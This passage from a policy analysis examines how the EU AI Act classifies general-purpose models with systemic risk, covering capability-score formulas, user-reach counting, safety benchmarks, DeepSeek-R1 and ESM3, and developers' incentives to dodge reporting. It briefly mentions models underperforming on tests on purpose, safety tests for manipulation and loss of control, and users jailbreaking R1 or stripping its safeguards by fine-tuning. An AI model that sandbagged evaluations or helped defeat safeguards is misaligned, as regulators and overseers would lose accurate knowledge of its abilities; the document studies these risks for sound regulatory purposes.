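The study on capabilities is the most detailed. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine the results of several benchmarks into one score. They leave open whether their method would be a suitable legal tool for classifying models.

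They use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. The method starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. The method finds the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models. The researchers interpret this sum, called the first principal component, as a measure of general capability.

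The calculation has five steps:

1. Run a wide range of models, from weak to strong, on every test.
2. Standardise each test by subtracting its average score and dividing by a scale factor for how widely the scores vary. This keeps a test with a wide spread from dominating the result.
3. Calculate the weight of each test in the first principal component.
4. Use the same averages, scale factors and weights to score any new model.
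5. Choose a reference model on the border of the most advanced group, and use its score as the cut-off.

In step 4 the score is

Score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where xᵢ is the new model's result on test i, mᵢ is the average, sᵢ is the scale factor and wᵢ is the weight. A score of zero corresponds to the average model in the original table. Because m, s and w are fixed, the formula reduces to a simple sum. With 33 models and four tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained

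Score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

where x₁ to x₄ are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order, as fractions between 0 and 1. For illustration they chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gave a cut-off of 0.99. Here are two invented models beside it.

| Test | What it contains | GPT-4o | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each | 0.735 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
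| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 0.439 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems | 0.476 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | Simple programming tasks | 0.902 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **Score** | | **0.99** | **1.89** | **0.67** |

For Model A the sum is 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.89, which is well above the cut-off. For Model B it is 1.72 + 1.37 + 1.15 + 1.68 − 5.25 = 0.67, which is below the cut-off even though Model B does better than GPT-4o in mathematics.

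The paper also offers a simpler version in which the Commission just averages the four test scores, since the tests have almost equal influence once standardised. Model A would get 0.725, GPT-4o 0.638 and Model B 0.608. The result is the same here, and anyone can check it.

Their full list also includes parts of two tests for AI agents, SWE-Bench-verified for software work and MLE-Bench for building machine-learning systems. These cost more to run. To spare weaker models the expense, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in tiers, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

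- A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and nobody assumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
- The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
- Models that get through both tiers take the other tests and receive an overall score.

Model B narrowly passes the first two tiers but fails on the overall score. The tiers can also exclude a strong specialised model. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on each of the other two tests would score 2.44 overall, far above the cut-off, but it would not get past the first test. The study does not make clear whether a model drops out in the second tier if it fails one of the two tests or only if it fails both.

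### How reliable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes would reorder the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.97 after they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. It was between 0.91 and 0.93 when they removed any one of the four tests, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when they removed two.

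The overall ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the effect of a legal cut-off depends on the order of the few models near it. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each test would typically move a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large scored 0.94, 0.05 below GPT-4o, so errors of that size could easily put it on the other side of the cut-off. A margin of error around the cut-off, or repeated testing of close cases, would help.

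The data also have obvious faults, and the authors call their table a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. A small Llama 2 model has a mathematics score of 73%, about the same as OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview. The authors estimated a few missing entries statistically, which may explain such oddities. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models, so a single score based on it leaves out nearly a third of that variation.

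Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold's computation, but the model scored only 0.52. It would fall in the systemic-risk class by FLOP count, but not by this formula with GPT-4o as the reference. Meta could have used such a result to support a rebuttal.

Providers could run most of the tests themselves. The study proposes that the regulator publish exact instructions, such as giving the models no worked examples and averaging three runs on most of the question tests. If the regulator used the same methods and got a substantially better result, its result would count. This rule is also one of the study's safeguards against providers that underperform on purpose.

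### What a reference model from 2026 would change

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, cut-offs and instructions every six months, and their own example shows why. It used GPT-4o as the reference model to represent the situation in February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do when it is o1-preview, which scored 2.79.

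Some of the tests were already becoming less useful in 2025. The authors thought that MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the maximum score. By May 2025 they considered it plausible that HumanEval could no longer distinguish between leading models. In February they had still seen room for improvement on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, but OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 95% on MATH-level-5. Models have improved greatly since then, so the four tests probably now show little difference between the best ones.

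Suppose, using invented figures, that a reference model from late 2026 scores 90% on MMLU-Pro, 92% on GPQA-diamond and 98% on each of the other two. The cut-off would rise to 4.29. Model A would fall far below it, and so would all 33 models in the original table, the best of which scored 3.11. A perfect model would score only 4.90.

A rival that did two percentage points worse on every test would score 4.09. The difference of 0.20 is not much larger than the effect of the random errors described above. The formula could still be used to identify a model that is far behind, but hardly to decide which of the leading models belong in the top group.

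A new reference model would therefore not be enough. The Commission would also need harder tests, and to set their weights it would have to run a range of models on them and repeat the calculation. The old scores and the 0.99 would then no longer be valid. The study's rule may also retire tests too late. It treats a test as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, although the regulator can lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions. In the study's table, the best HumanEval scores were 97%, 95% and 94%, so the test did not count as saturated, even though the authors already doubted its usefulness.

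Updates every six months would be difficult if each one needed a delegated act, because Parliament and the Council must have time to object. The Commission could more easily keep the list of tests in its guidelines. Frequent changes would also burden providers, whose models could be in the class in spring but not in autumn.

### Counting users

In their study on reach, Röttger and colleagues consider the harm that a widely used model can do even if it is not very capable. They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view or repeats a stereotype has little effect on any one person, but the effects add up over millions of conversations. They do not expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, but they think these milder harms are almost certainly happening already through ordinary use.

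One definition of reach is the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. If readers counted too, nearly every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

Whoever hosts a model would report its users every month. That could be the developer, a cloud company or a business that runs an open-weight model for its customers. For each model the host would give three figures:

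- registered users of its apps or websites
- separate internet addresses, for services that do not require registration
- customers who connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API)

People would count only if they sent more than a set number of requests that month. The regulator would then add up the figures from all hosts.

For example, one company offers an open-weight model in a chatbot with 1.2 million registered users. Another offers it without registration, and it is used from 300,000 internet addresses. A cloud company has 8,000 API customers, one of which uses the model in an app with 900,000 users. The total is 2,408,000. If the app's operator did not report, its 900,000 users would be represented only by the one API customer, and the total would be 1,508,000.

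This is a better measure than the annex's count of registered business users, especially for open-weight models. It still omits people who run a model only for themselves, and it counts a person twice if they use the same model through two companies, although Röttger and colleagues expect the effect of double counting to be negligible. They reject easier measures such as download figures, which do not show how many people use a model. They also reject surveys, because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

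The thresholds are still missing. Under the proposal, companies might have to report once they have thousands of users, and a model's reach might become relevant to systemic risk at millions, but the proposal lacks the data to set exact figures. Companies would therefore start reporting several months before the regulator chooses the thresholds.

They also leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for information, but a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model is not its provider. The Commission could probably collect figures from the developer's own services, but would need voluntary cooperation or a new law to get those from cloud hosts.

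Even with accurate figures, the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate more models because of their reach. The authors point out that designating more models would burden more companies, require different expertise from the regulator and draw it into political arguments about bias. Some of the duties would also help little. For instance, protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing about a bias that the model already shows to millions of people.

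### Testing for harmful behaviour

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable overall. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes two triggers for classification. One is general capability, measured with a set of benchmarks like the one above. The other is evidence from safety benchmarks, which test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, manipulates people, or behaves in ways that could lead to a loss of control.

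Because thorough safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would undergo the cheaper capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed the capability threshold, and models for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also undergo detailed safety tests.

This arrangement could miss some models that the second trigger is meant to find. Suppose a model has mediocre general scores but is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. If it raised no concerns about manipulation or loss of control, and its provider did not intend it for a sensitive use, it would never take the detailed cyber tests. Adding a short test for each major danger to the first tier would reduce this risk.

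In 2025, Vanschoren considered the tests for cybersecurity quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, covered 12 kinds of hazard, and many models failed more than 10% of it. One survey listed 144 sets of safety tests. Many of them dealt with very narrow questions or relied on test items written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren concluded that fixed tests cannot replace experts who try to make a model misbehave.

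Safety benchmarks are also hard to place under Annex XIII, because criterion (e) covers evaluations of "capabilities" and many safety tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as how often it refuses a dangerous request. The Commission could still consider such results, because the annex does not describe its list as exhaustive, or it could add a criterion for them by delegated act.

If a model helps a tester plan an attack, that is evidence for designating it, but a refusal would probably not count as evidence against designation. The refusal may be the result of a safeguard, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the provider would have to test it with its safeguards switched off.

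## Two models below the threshold: DeepSeek-R1 and ESM3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. The start-up EvolutionaryScale presented ESM3, a model that designs proteins, in June 2024. Both took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so under the Commission's guidelines neither developer has to report its model. Only designation could bring either model into the systemic-risk class. R1 would probably have qualified on the Annex XIII criteria when it came out. Before designating ESM3, the Commission would have to show that it is a general-purpose model.

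### How much computation R1 took

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is a third of the threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. But the European Commission offers this formula only for dense models, and idle parameters perform no operations.

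The hardware method supports the lower figure. V3's training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The architecture estimate is 33% of that, a normal utilisation rate for language models, although DeepSeek also used faster 8-bit arithmetic. Extending the model's context length took about 4% of the hours, which brings the total to roughly 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

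Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe what came next. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training rewards correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, trained this way for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step. The maximum length of an answer was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the maximum, the model would have written only 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At two operations per active parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the total would be at most around

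2.1 × 10^11 × 8 × 3.7 × 10^10 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 2% of pre-training. Over the same training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1 itself went through several more stages, including fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and two rounds of reinforcement learning. For some of the fine-tuning data, the developers generated many answers and kept the good ones. Under the Commission's rule, the computation used to generate the discarded answers counts too. The outside experts who studied the threshold for the Commission put R1's post-training at about 20%, far more than the estimate for R1-Zero. That would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

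R1 may also have benefited from computation that the legal total leaves out. Guo and Yang's team found that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. The team says it did not deliberately add such data in the last phase of pre-training.

### R1 beside the leading models of January 2025

*LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning equal to that of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA-diamond, compared with 75.9% and 59.1% for V3. DeepSeek already considered V3 comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

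These two scores allow a rough test with the formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues. To reach the cut-off based on GPT-4o, R1 would have needed only 40% on each of the two remaining tests, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. To match o1-preview, it would have needed 82% on each. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, which draws on the same collection as MATH-level-5 but includes easier problems, so it would very probably have passed the GPT-4o cut-off and perhaps the o1-preview one.

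The Commission might still have concluded that R1 was weak if it had tested the model with the token limit that put R1 near the bottom of Hobbhahn and colleagues' table.

R1 also had real weaknesses. Guo and colleagues report that it could not use tools such as search engines, was poor at producing structured output, and had improved little on V3 in software engineering. It sometimes reasoned and replied in English when the user wrote in another language. Under Annex XIII the picture is mixed:

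| Criterion | DeepSeek-R1 | Case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active | Strong if the Commission counts them all |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens, plus about 800,000 selected examples | Fairly strong |
| Computation | 3.4 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP; training V3 cost about $5.6 million at rental prices | Weak |
| Inputs and outputs | Text only | Neutral |
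| Capabilities | Equal to o1 in reasoning, but no use of tools | Strong |
| Business users in the EU | Anyone can download the weights, so registrations miss many users | Unclear |
| Registered end-users | Same problem | Unclear |

Capabilities should weigh more than computation in this decision, because a FLOP count is only indirect evidence of how a model compares with the most advanced ones. The Commission would have had a good case for designating DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, at least if it accepted that a model can be among the most advanced without using tools.

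R1's safeguards would not have changed this, because the Commission disregards them when it classifies a model. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's in May 2024. They acknowledge that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, and that others can remove its protections by training the public weights further.

But the Commission had no power to designate any model when R1 was released in January 2025, because Articles 51 and 52 began to apply only that August. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 a realistic reference model by July, which would have put R1 close to the border of the top group. The Commission has announced no designation of R1, and one would be hard to justify now that the leading models are far ahead of it.

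Newer DeepSeek models need their own assessment. V3 and R1 share one pre-training run, so they may legally be a single model, and further versions built on V3-Base would add to that model's compute total, while a new pre-training run would start a new count. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3 needed. If a later model passes that threshold, DeepSeek has to report it, and the Commission does not need to apply the Annex XIII criteria.

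### ESM3 and its three sizes

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, which resembles a language model but was trained on proteins. The model handles a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest. The researchers used it to make a new fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. They estimate that natural evolution would need more than 500 million years to produce a similar difference.

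Accounts differ on which version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The original paper gives the figure for the largest one. In the supplement to the journal version, which has the same title, Hayes (2025) lists each size separately:

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, including the open version | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 |
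| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 |

The formula 6 × P × D closely reproduces all three results. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, also links the figure to the 98-billion-parameter model. The developers believed at the time that nobody had used more computation to train a biological model. The figure was about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which is too high by a factor of about 400. The error affects their legal argument because they concentrate on this version, the only one whose weights anyone can download. They write that it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission ordinarily starts to regard a model as general-purpose, but it reaches less than 3% of that figure.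 Only the large version exceeds it. Users can reach the medium and large versions only through an interface with safety filters.

### Would ESM3 make a biological attack easier?

Qureshi and colleagues want developers of such models to have the duties in Article 55, because a tool that helps design medicines might also help someone design a weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, all concerned with designing, developing and producing the agent. They based these subjective ratings on ESM3's documentation and did not test them in experiments. They acknowledge that their model of an attack simplifies practical obstacles such as obtaining materials, gaining laboratory access and avoiding detection.

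Peppin and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). As Qureshi and colleagues summarise their position, current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add much real-world risk. They also caution that risk is hard to assess because few robust models of biological risk exist.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a tool must be decisive on its own to matter. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson to argue that small improvements at several steps can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of them, the overall chance roughly doubles to 0.5^3 × 0.6^4, or 1.6%.

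The same arithmetic also supports Peppin and colleagues. If one of the other three steps has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance with the tool is about 0.003%. Doubling a risk that small may still matter when the possible harm is enormous, but it is weak evidence that ESM3 in particular is dangerous.

The open version is also less useful for work on viruses than the argument suggests. Its developers filtered the training data as a precaution, and Hayes reports that this substantially reduced its ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but not in other proteins. This shows how hard it can be to tell a missing capability from a safeguard, a problem that also arises with rebuttals.

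### Whether a protein model can be general-purpose

Although Annex XIII names biological sequences, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. It could not designate a specialised model even if that model scored highly on all seven criteria.

The European Commission's usual test requires a model to have used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and to be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Qureshi and colleagues take "language" to mean human language and conclude that ESM3 does not qualify.

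They go slightly too far when they write that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage. Hayes and colleagues explain that users can include keywords describing a protein's function, and that the model can predict such keywords itself. But these are biological labels, and it would be a stretch to call predicting them generating language, since a model that does so cannot hold a conversation or write a report.

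The guidelines are more flexible than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They can still cover a model that fails the usual test if it is exceptionally general and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's examples of excluded models include one for modelling weather patterns or physical systems, which looks similar to ESM3. But the Commission excludes that model partly because it is competent only at a narrow set of tasks.

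ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, and annotate functions. These could count as distinct tasks, since biologists long used separate programs for several of them, or as variations on the single task of filling in missing information about a protein. The Act does not say whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose.

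The best argument for including ESM3 comes from recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as displaying significant generality. A self-supervised model learns without people labelling each example, for example by predicting hidden parts of the data. ESM3 learns this way, and even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters.

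This argument is stronger for the large version of ESM3 than for the open one. The Commission used several models about the size of the open version to set its 10^23 criterion, including a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. The open version trained on about 320 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth as many, so the Commission could reasonably doubt that this is "a large amount of data". A literal reading of the recital would also cover a weather model with a billion parameters, however narrow its use. Recital 99 supports a narrower reading, because it gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example.

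The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII is not decisive either. The legislators may have included it because they expected to regulate models like ESM3, but it would have a purpose even if they did not, because a general chatbot can also learn to read and write protein sequences.

Even if ESM3 is general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues rely on its possible contribution to an attack, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models rather than by danger. ESM3 would score far below any leading chatbot on a broad set of tests, so the Commission would have to compare it with other biological models. The annex seems to allow this, since it refers to thresholds for each type of input and output.

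Qureshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They overstate how firmly the guidelines exclude it but are right about the practical result. Designation could have made up for a computing threshold that was too high for an efficiently trained model like R1, but it cannot make up for a definition that is too narrow, because all three routes into the systemic-risk class are open only to general-purpose models. The Commission can change the threshold and Annex XIII by delegated act, but not the definition in Article 3(63).

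### Four remedies for specialised models

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest is for the Commission to interpret "generality" and "distinct tasks" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing rules. This requires no new legislation, but EvolutionaryScale could cite the Commission's own guidelines to challenge the designation in court. Designation would also come late for the open version, because the usual safety measure, restricting who can use the model, no longer works once people have downloaded the weights.

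The Commission could also revise the guidelines without involving Parliament or the Council. It could drop the language requirement, add an exception to it, or introduce a test for whether a model is general within a specialised field. Qureshi and colleagues see designation as the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer to combine it with revised guidelines, which would give other developers clearer notice.

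A revision could also affect other biological models, such as AlphaFold, RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2, which Qureshi and colleagues say may fall into the same gap. If these were classified as general-purpose models, their providers could owe the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright, which do little to prevent misuse. The duties that address biological risk would apply only if the Commission also designated the models as posing systemic risk. The guidelines cannot extend the Act beyond its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret.

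The most reliable solution would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Legislators would have to change more than Article 51, because the Act also defines systemic risk by reference to general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues expect this to take a long time. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

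The last proposal is to use other EU laws. The export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, already cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological AI models. Adding the weights would help control transfers to other countries, but would not stop misuse inside the EU. The proposed European Biotech Act could require developers of biological tools to assess the risks, however general or specialized the tools are. This would suit ESM3 better than a law written mainly for chatbots, because the duties could depend on what a model can do in biology. These initiatives were still at an early stage when Qureshi and colleagues wrote in May 2026.

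## Why developers report, delay or stay below the threshold

As far as outsiders know, DeepSeek-R1 and ESM3 stayed below 10^25 FLOP for reasons unrelated to EU law. Other developers may plan with the threshold in mind. A developer that expects to exceed it can report the model, delay the report or not report it at all. It can also change the model or its training to avoid having to report.

### When silence would pay

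Take a developer whose model has passed the threshold. C is the cost of the systemic-risk duties, F is the fine for staying silent, and p is the chance that the Commission finds out. A developer that reports pays C. If the Commission catches a silent developer, the developer pays the fine and then has to carry out the duties as well, so silence has an expected cost of p × (F + C). Silence is cheaper when

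p × (F + C) < C, or p < C / (F + C).

The three companies below are invented. Each is shown with the highest fine the Act allows, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The costs of meeting the duties are illustrative.

| Turnover | Maximum fine | Cost of the duties | Silence pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | €20 million | 6.25% |
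| €500 million | €15 million | €20 million | 57% |
| €100 million | €15 million | €5 million | 25% |

The company with a turnover of €500 million has the most to gain from not notifying the regulator, because complying with its duties would cost more than the largest possible fine.

The Commission may well fine a company less than the maximum. If the fine is a tenth of the maximum, the figure for the largest company rises from 6.25% to 40%, and for the smallest from 25% to 77%. But a developer that doesn't notify has to stay undiscovered for years. If the Commission has a 5% chance of finding the model each year, its chance of finding it within five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

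Published estimates of C are scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For a model that cost €100 million, that is €70,000 to €1.34 million. At the higher cost and with the maximum fine, staying silent would be financially worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below 0.4% for the largest company in the table and 8% for the smallest.

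The real cost may be higher than The Future Society estimated. The nonprofit, which was arguing for stricter rules, based its estimate on Parliament's draft of the law, before the Code of Practice existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. For example, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a cybersecurity breach, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The same article cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk AI system, but different duties apply to those systems.

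The cost of compliance, C, also depends on what a developer already does. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities and secures their weights pays only for the remaining measures and the paperwork. The leading developers therefore probably gain less from not notifying than a company that has caught up quickly and has no safety team.

### What the formula leaves out

A developer that fails to notify risks losing business as well as being fined. The Commission can restrict or withdraw its model, and customers such as banks may avoid a supplier that has hidden something from its regulator. If L is the value of this lost business, staying silent is profitable only when p is below C / (F + L + C). For the smallest company in the table, a loss of €30 million would lower that limit from 25% to 10%. A developer that loses the AI Office's trust may also face closer scrutiny for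 years.

A slower launch, by contrast, makes staying silent more attractive. The Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval, so reporting does not delay the launch, but the risk assessment might. Suppose the largest company expects to earn €10 million a month from the model in the EU and the assessment delays the launch by two months. Its cost of complying doubles to €40 million, and staying silent is then cheaper if the chance of discovery is below about 12%, up from 6.25%.

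### Putting off the report

Developers had an incentive to delay during the first year of the duty to notify, because the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission's guidelines said that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against providers that were "not fully compliant on that date". A developer that reported in July 2026, almost a year late, may therefore have avoided a fine.

Developers can gain time by building on a model that was on the market before August 2025. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so a developer could release a much-improved version in 2026 and argue that it has until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's reading of the law allows this, but the developer has to keep using a base model that is more than a year old.

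A developer can also wait until after the main run to decide whether to add a reasoning stage, which keeps its first estimate below the threshold. But a company that always adds such a stage would find it hard to claim that it hadn't planned to. Its internal plans and chip reservations would probably show what it had intended.

### Keeping the official total low

A developer could pass the threshold but estimate that it had stayed below it. Suppose it trains a model on 4,000 H100 chips for 88 days. At 40% utilisation the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but at 33% it is 9.9 × 10^24, and both rates are normal for language models. The two results also differ by less than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

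The margin of error does not make it lawful to report the lower figure if the developer knows it is wrong, and after a training run the developer normally has records of how well the chips performed. Using a low estimate is safest before training starts, when nobody can yet prove that the assumption about chip performance was wrong. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters and that cloud companies identify their biggest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Both measures would help to find undeclared training runs.

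Developers could also use the exclusion for public synthetic data to stay below the threshold. If the developer in the worked example published all the text it had generated, its total would fall from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would no longer apply even though the model had not changed. Competitors could then train on the same text, at a commercial cost to the developer. The Commission could also object. It excludes public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public material, but a developer can easily recognise text it generated itself. Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition gives developers an incentive to comply technically while defeating its purpose.

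### Training just below the threshold

It is legal to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it costs little if the developer had planned only slightly more. By the capability formula of Ho and colleagues, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 lowers the score by

0.168 × ln(1.1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.018,

which better algorithms make up for in about three weeks. Cutting a run from 10^26 to 10^25 lowers the score by 0.39, or about 16 months of progress. A company that wants to lead the field would hardly accept that. One that trains mid-sized models could easily aim for just below the threshold.

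The lawyer Sandra Wachter objects that the threshold encourages providers "to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them less dangerous. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes this objection and estimates how much training computation several techniques can save.

| Technique | Estimated saving | Treatment in the EU total |
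|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to about 90% | Training the parent model does not count |
| Expansion: the developer enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% | Training the original model counts, but the saving remains |
| Longer thinking: the model uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to answer | About 99% | Does not count |

These figures are rough because the experiments behind them had other purposes. In one cited set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation than ordinary ones to reach the same performance. At that rate, a developer could replace a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with one of 8 × 10^24.

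Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust for these savings, for instance by assuming that reusing a model saves up to a factor of ten. The rules would then cover more models, but they would also cover many weak ones because the true saving varies so much from case to case.

Longer thinking looks like the most powerful technique, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on it. But it is a poor way to avoid the law with a mass-market product, because the developer pays for the extra computation with every answer. It would suit a company that sells a few very valuable answers, such as drug designs.

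Developers can also move computation from pre-training to reasoning training, which counts in full toward the threshold but achieves more per operation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% as much computation as pre-training GPT-4o.

All these techniques also save money or improve the product, so using them is not evidence that a developer wanted to avoid the rules. The Commission does not need to prove a motive to designate such a model, but it must notice how capable the model is.

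### Splitting the work between companies

Several companies could divide a model's training so that each one's changes stay within the rough one-third test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a second adds 30% more compute, and a third adds 30% to the new total. Training the final model took 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, but under this test none of the three has to report it if each measures its share against the model it received.

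This would work only for companies that are independent of each other. The Commission counts work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, and if several organisations develop a model together, it usually treats the coordinator as the provider. It may also look at who controls the weights. Companies that arranged such a chain to avoid the law would need contracts and shared plans, which would be good evidence against them.

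The arrangement is more likely to arise by accident. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so almost everyone who adapts a model stays below the one-third limit.

### Keeping a model out of the EU

A developer can avoid the duties completely by not offering its model in the EU. This makes financial sense only if it expects to make less than C in profit there. For a leading model, a market the size of the EU should normally be worth far more than the €20 million in the example.

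The developer also has to prevent others from bringing the model into the EU. If it supplies a company outside the EU that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer is still the provider, unless it has excluded use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company that sells the product becomes the provider. That company might be a small app maker without the training records or staff to assess a frontier model's risks, in which case nobody could properly carry out the provider's duties.

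Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. This shows that a large company is willing to withhold models from the EU if it dislikes the rules enough. But the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, so it is not evidence that Meta wanted to avoid the systemic-risk class.

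### Doing badly on tests

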